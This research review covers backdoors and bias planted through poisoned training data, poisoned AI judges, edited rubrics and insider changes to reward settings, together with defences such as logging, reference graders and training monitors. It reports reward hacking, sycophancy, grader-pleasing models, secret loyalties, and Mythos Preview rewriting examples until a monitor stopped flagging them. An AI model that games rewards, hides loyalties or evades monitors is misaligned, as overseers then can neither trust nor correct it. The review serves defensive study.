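Ordinary tests would have revealed little, because without the trigger the poisoned models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of those of models trained on clean data, and they performed the tasks about as well. But the safety scores were only 28% to 38% before any training, so this test may not detect subtle damage. The attack also worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where poisoned mathematics prompts raised the success rate from 22.5% to 84.2%. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the trigger's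 effect.

Guo and colleagues then compared this backdoor with ones planted through SFT and RLHF, training on poisoned data alone. SFT needed only about 50 examples to match the effect of 200 RLVR prompts, and RLHF produced the weakest backdoor. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200 poisoned records, the SFT backdoor succeeded more often on requests like those in training (78.8% against 68.9%), but the RLVR backdoor succeeded more often on harmful tasks for agents and coding assistants (81.9% against 38.9%). Two defences designed for backdoors cut the SFT backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%, while the RLVR backdoor still succeeded 57.0% and 61.0% of the time.

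These figures suggest that a backdoor learned by reinforcement can generalize further and persist better than one learned by imitation. But the two attacks also used different triggers. The SFT attack used a short trigger, while the RLVR attack used a long passage of instructions that had some effect even without poisoning. Adding that passage to harmful requests raised their success rate on an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18% on one benchmark, and poisoned training raised it to 59%. Part of the apparent generalization could therefore come from the trigger's wording.

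Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long trigger is also the attack's main weakness. A developer who read the reinforcement prompts might notice 200 unusually long ones. The four defences the researchers tested all worked on the finished model rather than the prompts, and lowered the attack's success by only about 10% on average.

### Poisoning a judge's training data

A fine-tuned judge learns from examples of verdicts, so an attacker can poison it in much the same way as a reward model. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100,000 examples to score answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned some of the examples to make the judge give top marks to answers containing a trigger. Poisoning about 1,000 examples (1%) raised the average score for the attacker's answers from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of those answers got the top score.

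That result assumes an attacker who can choose the poisoned examples and change their text and scores. Tong and colleagues also tested attackers with weaker access who poisoned 10% of the data. The table shows average scores when the trigger was a single rare word.

| What the attacker controls | Score before | Score after | Answers given the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
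| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

Attackers who controlled only the text had little success with other triggers, and scores fell slightly when the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure. But an attacker who also controlled the scores, as a dishonest annotator might, could use a writing style to raise the average score from 2.38 to 4.62. This attack was less stealthy, because the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%.

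The attacker in *BadJudge* controls both the judge and the model being judged, which Tong and colleagues trained to put the trigger in every answer. This is realistic for someone cheating on a leaderboard. In reinforcement learning, the assistant would have to find the trigger by itself, which would be easier if the trigger were a common writing style rather than a rare word. The study didn't train any assistant on the judge's scores, so its 1% can't be compared directly with the 5% of preference pairs that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a backdoor in an assistant.

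The same team poisoned 10% of the training data of a small safety judge, a Llama model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. They report in their summary that it then missed 89% of toxic prompts, but their detailed results give 82.9%. The judge missed 45.0% before the attack, so poisoning added about 38 percentage points. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%.

### Changing only the words of a rubric

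An attacker who can edit a rubric doesn't need to poison any training data. Even without an attack, judges can be very sensitive to their criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

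*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied rubric edits designed to escape notice. A developer typically checks a new rubric by measuring how often the judge agrees with human preferences on a benchmark, then uses the judge on other kinds of prompts. The attacker tried to lower the judge's accuracy on these target prompts while keeping it steady on the benchmark. The attacker could rewrite the rubric and test it on small samples of both sets of prompts, but couldn't change the judge or the answers. The table shows the results for the main judge, Qwen3-14B.

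| What the rubric measures | Benchmark accuracy, original | Benchmark accuracy, edited | Target accuracy, original | Target accuracy, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real conversations | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, creative tasks | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, first pair of datasets | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, second pair of datasets | 67.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 62.7% |

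The largest losses were 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. The 27.9-point loss is exceptional; the other three were between 4.6 and 9.5 points. Rewriting the rubric at random, without any feedback on performance, also lowered target accuracy by 4.7 points on real conversations, about half as much as the deliberate attack. Some loss can happen by accident, so a developer who found a drop of four or five points would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

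Reading the rubric might not help either, because in blind comparisons human reviewers and two AI models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. The edits also worked on judges they weren't designed for, so switching to another company's model wouldn't have solved the problem. In the worst harmlessness case, the same edited rubric lowered target accuracy from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

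Ding and colleagues next trained models with DPO, using the judge's choices as preference labels. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer between an assistant trained with the edited rubric and one trained with the original. The assistant trained with the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on real conversations and 41.7% on the second harmlessness target, where 50% would mean no difference.

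It also did worse on prompts from the benchmark where the rubric had seemed harmless. When both training and testing used only the harmlessness benchmark, it won just 33.7% of comparisons. The judge's overall accuracy had stayed the same, but it may have made different mistakes, which the assistant then learned through DPO. In one example, an edited helpfulness rubric favoured shorter answers, and the trained assistant gave one-word replies to questions that needed a brief explanation.

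Chen, Han and colleagues say that replacing the rubric later cannot reverse this kind of damage. That is true in the narrow sense that a new rubric doesn't change a model that has already finished training. Further training on good labels might still repair the model, as clean training did for some of the backdoors planted through SFT.

Ding and colleagues don't test whether an assistant would learn the same bias from on-policy training, in which the judge scores the assistant's own answers.

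### Can reinforcement find a judge's bias?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing this. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer didn't intend. Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. The team built a training environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge:

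$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

The clean reward comes from a judge applying the rubric. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has the favoured feature and 0 if not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so an answer with the feature and a clean reward of 0.4 beats one that lacks the feature but has a clean reward of 0.8.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following data (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). They tried four biases on each dataset: towards particular words, a rigid format, a tone of blessing, and self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among good answers than poor ones early in training.

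| Dataset | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Training step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | Not exploited |
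| HealthBench | Format | – | Not exploited |

The model generally found a bias sooner if the favoured feature already appeared in good answers. This is expected, since training that rewards good answers also makes their other features more common. But six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and the two slowest both involved self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model missed the other two biases because it rarely produced those features, as the sampling argument predicts.

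Once exploitation began, the favoured feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The exception was format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made the model find a bias sooner but barely changed how fast the feature spread afterwards.

The biases also damaged the skills the model was supposed to be learning. On an instruction-following test, training with the clean judge raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the clean judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Some of this damage would not have shown up on a general chat benchmark. After instruction-following training, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which itself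 uses an AI judge, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5.

CHERRL is therefore direct evidence that a biased judge can corrupt an assistant through reinforcement alone, without poisoned demonstrations. But the added biases were simple, and the judge applied them to every prompt. An edited rubric like those of Ding and colleagues has subtler effects spread over many judgments, and a backdoor would earn a reward only on the few prompts containing the trigger. Either could be harder for a model to discover during training.

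### A good judge can apply a bad rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning can go wrong without an attacker, which makes deliberate bias harder to recognize. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

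However, a better judge didn't make up for the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with the strong judge, three leading models preferred the trained assistant to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained assistant's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The rubric's weights are a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The team didn't retrain with different weights, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that someone could bias an assistant by leaving a few criteria out of the rubric, without writing anything false or making the judge less accurate.

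### How well do the defences work?

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards against edited rubrics. They gave the judge worked examples with correct verdicts, took a majority vote among three judges, and required the edited rubric to preserve accuracy on a second benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points of target accuracy the judge still lost.

| What the rubric measures | No defence | Worked examples | Three judges | Second benchmark |
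|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real conversations | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative tasks | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, first pair | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, second pair | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

A second benchmark helped most in three cases but did nothing against the largest attack. A benchmark can reveal only changes that affect its own prompts. Extra judges helped little because they all read the same edited rubric. Even without a shared attack, different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two. They also found no tests of methods for combining judges during reinforcement learning.

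Model merging worked much better against the poisoned judges in *BadJudge*. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two judges, one trained to score answers and the other to choose between them. Merging reduced the share of the attacker's answers given the top score from 93.8% to 0%, compared with 6.25% after further training on clean data and 75% after adding worked examples to the prompt. Merging also raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 45.0% to 53.8%.

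Merging worked even though both judges were poisoned, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the two learned the backdoor differently because they produced different kinds of verdict, and averaging weakened both versions. These tests used only the rare-word trigger. Merging can't help against an edited rubric, because the rubric is in the prompt and would mislead the merged judge too.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false approvals during reinforcement learning, while a model was learning to exploit the judge. In one, researchers trained judges to reject strings that had previously fooled them. The average number of false approvals per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the assistants collapsed into producing such strings. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

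Developers can also check for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the scores suggests that the assistant is exploiting the training judge. The comparison could reveal a bias in the training judge's weights, but the gap might not grow if both judges read the same edited rubric. The medical results of Mahmoud and colleagues show why the second judge should sometimes grade without the rubric.

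Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measure how far the assistant's ordinary answers differ from those it gives when it can see the rubric. Within each run, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger judges' scores, and it showed when training with the weak judge had stopped helping. Since it measures progress towards the rubric, it would probably not reveal bias in the rubric itself.

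Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for changes in the assistant's answers. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the hidden bias. The agent detected the exploitation in all six CHERRL runs where it occurred, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with reward hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm during ordinary training.

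## Which parts of reward design could an insider bias quietly?

An insider could probably bias training the most, with the least notice, by changing a rubric or the weights on different reward signals. Developers adjust both for ordinary reasons, and one edit can affect every answer the model writes during training. Public evidence suggests that such an edit could make a common trait much more common, but nobody has shown that it could give a model a hidden goal.

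The poison fraction limits an outside attacker, because each false label affects only one preference pair, but it hardly limits an insider who can change the grader. If a model writes eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, a one-sentence edit to the judge's instructions applies to all 800,000 scores. The sampling problem remains, since no grader can reward an answer that the model never writes. But the insider's main concern is whether colleagues will notice the change or its effects.

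### Who counts as an insider?

In *AI Integrity*, a threat model for secret changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rate insiders "moderately likely" to attempt one, behind nation-states. The two groups overlap because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee. Other insiders might act from ideology or a personal grievance. These ratings are the researchers' own judgment. The real attack they describe came from an outsider, who planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

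Poisoning post-training data probably takes inside access in most cases, because most of the data is private. Developers probably vet it less strictly than text from the open internet, and an insider can study the filters beforehand. Executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their actions. Junior researchers lack that authority, but they work directly on training data and model weights, and their actions attract less attention.

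Banerjee and Aarne focus on poisoned data, so applying their threat model to graders is an inference. It seems reasonable, since rubrics and reward settings are also internal and change often.

The insider may be an AI model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily for coding and generating data, might poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic saw essentially no sign of a motive. But it rated its data checks as only a weak safeguard, partly because automatic filters covered much but not all of the training data and could not catch tampering that happened after they ran.

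### Eight places to look

In the table, "no direct test" means that none of the studies discussed so far isolated a deliberate change to that component.

| Component | What one change reaches | Closest public evidence | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling guidelines | Every pair that annotators label afterwards | No direct test | Labelling the same pairs under both versions |
| Data filters | Every record that passes through | A backdoored safety classifier | Planted test records; a log of discarded records |
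| Rubric text | Every answer graded with it | Edited rubrics that passed a benchmark | Regrading stored answers with the old rubric |
| Choice of judge | Every answer the judge grades | Judges with an added bias (CHERRL) | A reference judge from another developer |
| Answer keys | One prompt per key | Wrong keys and poisoned prompts in RLVR | Recomputing the keys; reading the prompts |
| Reward weights | Every answer that the reweighted signal scores | CHERRL; an accident at OpenAI | Rescoring with the old weights; a comparison run |
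| Prompt mix | Where all the other rewards apply | No direct test | Counts by topic and source for each version |
| Checkpoint selection | The whole model, but only within existing variation | No direct test | Scores for every candidate, including those rejected |

The evidence is strongest for rubric edits, because Ding and colleagues' harmful rubrics passed a benchmark and appealed to reviewers. Assistants trained with these rubrics were often no better than before training, or were worse. One assistant, trained with an edited harmlessness rubric on both benchmark and target prompts, won only 23.9% of benchmark comparisons against an assistant trained with the original rubric.

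Guidelines for human annotators have a similar role, but an insider would probably find them harder to change quietly. Everyone who labels data has to read them, and some annotators would presumably ask why they had changed.

A biased filter can be harder to find than a biased label because it leaves records out. If a filter drops most criticism of one company, every record that remains may still be accurate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary tests, in which the developer plants known bad records and checks that the filter catches them. These tests could reveal a filter that lets poison through, but not one that discards too much good material. To detect that kind of filter, the developer has to run the old and new filters on the same data and compare what each removes.

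Some filters are trained models, which an attacker can poison. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier's robustness fell too little for adversarial testing to reveal the change.

An insider could bias the reward through the choice of judge model, without falsifying any record. Al Masoud and colleagues list a judge's size, specialization and alignment training among the factors that affect its bias and consistency. A developer may have good reasons to use any of several models, so an insider who chose one for its bias could defend the choice on cost or speed.

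Answer keys are probably the least attractive target. A false key affects only one prompt, so the effect still depends on the fraction of keys poisoned, and in mathematics anyone can recompute the answer. Recomputing might not find a backdoor like the one Guo and colleagues planted, though, because it depended on unusual prompts and an accurate checker. The checking program affects many more prompts than any single key, but developers can review it like any other code.

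An insider could bias the prompt mix, which gets too little attention, by dropping a topic. Clean training seems to remove a planted behaviour most reliably when the training data covers that behaviour, so the omission could leave the behaviour in place without the insider adding anything harmful.

An insider who selects checkpoints can exploit only the differences that already exist between versions of a model. Suppose eight candidates are equally good but vary in how often they show some trait, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Picking the candidate that shows the trait most often gives a rate about 1.4 points above the mean, on average. The effect is small, but it leaves little evidence because every candidate came from a training run that nobody tampered with. Writing down the selection rule before the results come in would make this bias harder to introduce.

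### What a small bonus does to a common trait

Suppose an insider adds 0.1 to the score of any answer with a certain trait, such as recommending a particular shop, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05. If answers with and without the trait otherwise score the same, the optimum multiplies the odds of the trait by

$$e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

A trait that starts in 5% of answers has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 0.39, or 28% of answers. The table compares this with a bonus a tenth as large.

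| Share of answers before | After a bonus of 0.01 | After a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 28% |
| 30% | 34% | 76% |

Very rare traits stay rare, and the limits in the table hold only if training keeps the KL penalty.

A developer who watched only the average reward would probably miss the change from 5% to 28%, because the bonus would contribute only 0.028 points to the average. Counting the answers that have the trait would easily reveal the change. In 200 answers from each version of the model, about 10 would have the trait before and 56 after.

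The smaller bonus is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 5% from 6% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 7,500 answers from each version. A large developer can generate that many answers cheaply, but knowing which trait to count is harder.

### What accidental cases show

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without a release test for sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

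Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

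This is the clearest public example of a change in the balance of rewards that got past a major developer's checks. How much the votes contributed is unclear, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison run without the votes.

A second case gives better evidence about a single reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Investigators traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same tasks without them.

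The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion even though the reward didn't apply. OpenAI also found many examples of the habit in the demonstration data for GPT-5.5, so a bias that began in the rewards had reached the SFT data. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward from training, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than its predecessor.

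These cases are only indirect evidence about deliberate bias, because nobody was trying to hide either change. An insider who knew the release tests could choose a trait that they didn't cover. But a preference for one company might spread less easily than flattery or playful metaphors, which users and graders had some reason to like. These are also only the accidents that people noticed. Users and staff spotted the flattery within days, while the goblins took about four months to explain, and a slighter bias might never have prompted an investigation.

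Anthropic reported a different kind of accident in April 2026. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which Anthropic had meant to exclude. Rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to hide its thinking, though Anthropic is uncertain whether that happened. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the development of several models even though Anthropic was actively looking for problems in its training environments.

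### A tendency or an agenda?

A biased reward might give a model a tendency, such as recommending one company more often. In principle, it might also give the model the goal of helping that company, so that it works out how to do so, acts on it and hides the reason. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* similarly distinguishes subtly favouring someone from reasoning strategically on their behalf.

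*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation, deliberately instilled, towards advancing the interests of a particular actor, called the "principal". Loyalties differ in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses its actions. They range from narrow ones, such as inserting one fixed flaw after a password, to broad ones, where the model looks for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation. Whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods is still an open question.

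Rewards could give a model an agenda because they can favour any answer that helps the company, whereas a demonstration gives the model particular words to reproduce. Across enough different tasks, the most reliable way to earn the reward might be to learn the goal of helping the company. Anthropic raises the related possibility that rewarding long-term planning could in theory lead a model to seek power, even if training rewarded only harmless outcomes.

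A simple bonus can't distinguish a model with the goal of helping the company from one with only a habit of favoring it, because both earn the same reward. It also gives the model no reason to hide its preference. To reward the goal itself, the grader would have to identify what helps the company in each new situation, and someone would have to write instructions for that or train a model to do it. This would leave much more for a reviewer to find than a small change in weights.

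The model might also learn to please graders. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and describes explicit reasoning of this kind in training versions of several frontier models. A model trained with a biased grader might favour the company when it expects such a grader and behave normally otherwise. In some tests, this could look like a hidden loyalty without being one.

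The closest experimental evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when users already seemed inclined towards them. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the activating condition and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

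To make the loyalty this precise, Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 training conversations, including many counterexamples in which the model refused. When they left the counterexamples out, the 7-billion-parameter model also misbehaved in 22% of conversations without the condition and 19% of those about other politicians. By contrast, a simple trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

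A plain bonus would probably be imprecise in the same way, because it includes no counterexamples. The goblin habit spread beyond its intended setting, and the reward model that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned to favour Coca-Cola also favoured most of the same answers when they named Pepsi instead. This kind of spread makes a bias less useful to the insider and easier for others to notice.

Anthropic has the most relevant evidence from a real training pipeline. Its researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models but have not found that small changes to production training readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic puts limited weight on this result because the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

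*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) is more pessimistic about the long run. It finds little evidence so far that loyalties will generalize in unintended ways, and argues that the danger will grow once AI systems can train their successors and pass a loyalty on. But a loyalty has to stay hidden and survive later training, and the essay argues that installing one would probably be too hard for a single researcher without much help from AI.

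No published experiment appears to have tried to instil loyalty to a particular person or organization through biased on-policy rewards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats poisoned data as the route to a secret loyalty, which may be one reason the reward route has been studied less. For now, a quiet change to the rewards is much more likely to produce a tendency than a loyalty. A tendency could still do serious harm in a widely used model, and it requires no hidden reasoning.

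Favouritism in a model does not prove that an insider put it there. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI described this as unintended behaviour that arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Checking the grader as well as the model

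Testing the finished model is a poor way to find a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple auditing techniques, including direct questions and partly written answers for the model to complete. None detected the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. An AI model that read samples of the training data did better. It could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, though with more false alarms.

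An insider who changes only the grader leaves no poisoned conversations to find. The evidence is in the scores instead, so the developer has to keep them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs of every change to training data and filters, a record of which model wrote each synthetic example, and cryptographic signatures on saved versions of the model. For graders, the developer would also need to log the rubric, the judge's exact version, the reward weights and a sample of answers with their scores. Anyone investigating a model's strange habit could then rescore the old answers, much as OpenAI did with the goblins.

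Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to authorize changes to datasets and filters. The same rule makes sense for rubrics and weights. But a harmful rubric can look reasonable, so the second reviewer also needs a list of the answers whose ranking changed, ideally including answers to prompts from outside the usual benchmark.

Sampling what the grader receives takes little effort and can catch large errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed Anthropic's error in that code. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at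 most a 1% chance of including a faulty one.

A better test for rare problems is to alter one thing and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research proposes altering only the chain of thought, which should make no difference to the reward. A developer worried about favouritism could swap one company's name for another's. As the Coca-Cola result shows, this swap can miss a bias that has spread to a rival, because the two scores would barely differ. Removing the recommendation altogether would be a useful second test.

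Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch errors like Anthropic's before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. That is an outsider's guess, and finding deliberate bias would take more work.

An independent reference grader, with a rubric the insider can't edit, can rescore a sample of answers without influencing training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one attacker is unlikely to plant the same loyalty at every major developer, so models from several companies could check each other. Those models may still share ordinary biases.

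Access to the reference grader has to be limited too. Anthropic tested its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking, and the monitor reliably flagged about 90% of them. When Mythos Preview rewrote detected examples once to make them less obvious, the monitor still rated all of them as severe issues. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistic because its models aren't trained against the monitor, but an insider who could query the monitor freely would have much the same advantage.

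For larger changes, a developer can train one model with the old grader and another with the new one, then compare their answers. Even honest runs differ by chance, so the developer would need several of each to recognize a small bias. Short runs could also end before a bias appears, since it can take hundreds of steps, as self-praise did in the CHERRL experiments. Rescoring stored answers takes less compute and avoids the random variation between runs, so it makes sense to do that first and save comparison runs for changes that alter many rankings.

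None of these checks works well if the insider can switch them off. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that, by default, developers trust nobody, including executives, with access to the training pipeline. Two-person review offers little protection if one reviewer can give the other orders. At least one person who approves grader changes should therefore report to someone else, and the logs should be stored where the people requesting the changes can't edit them.
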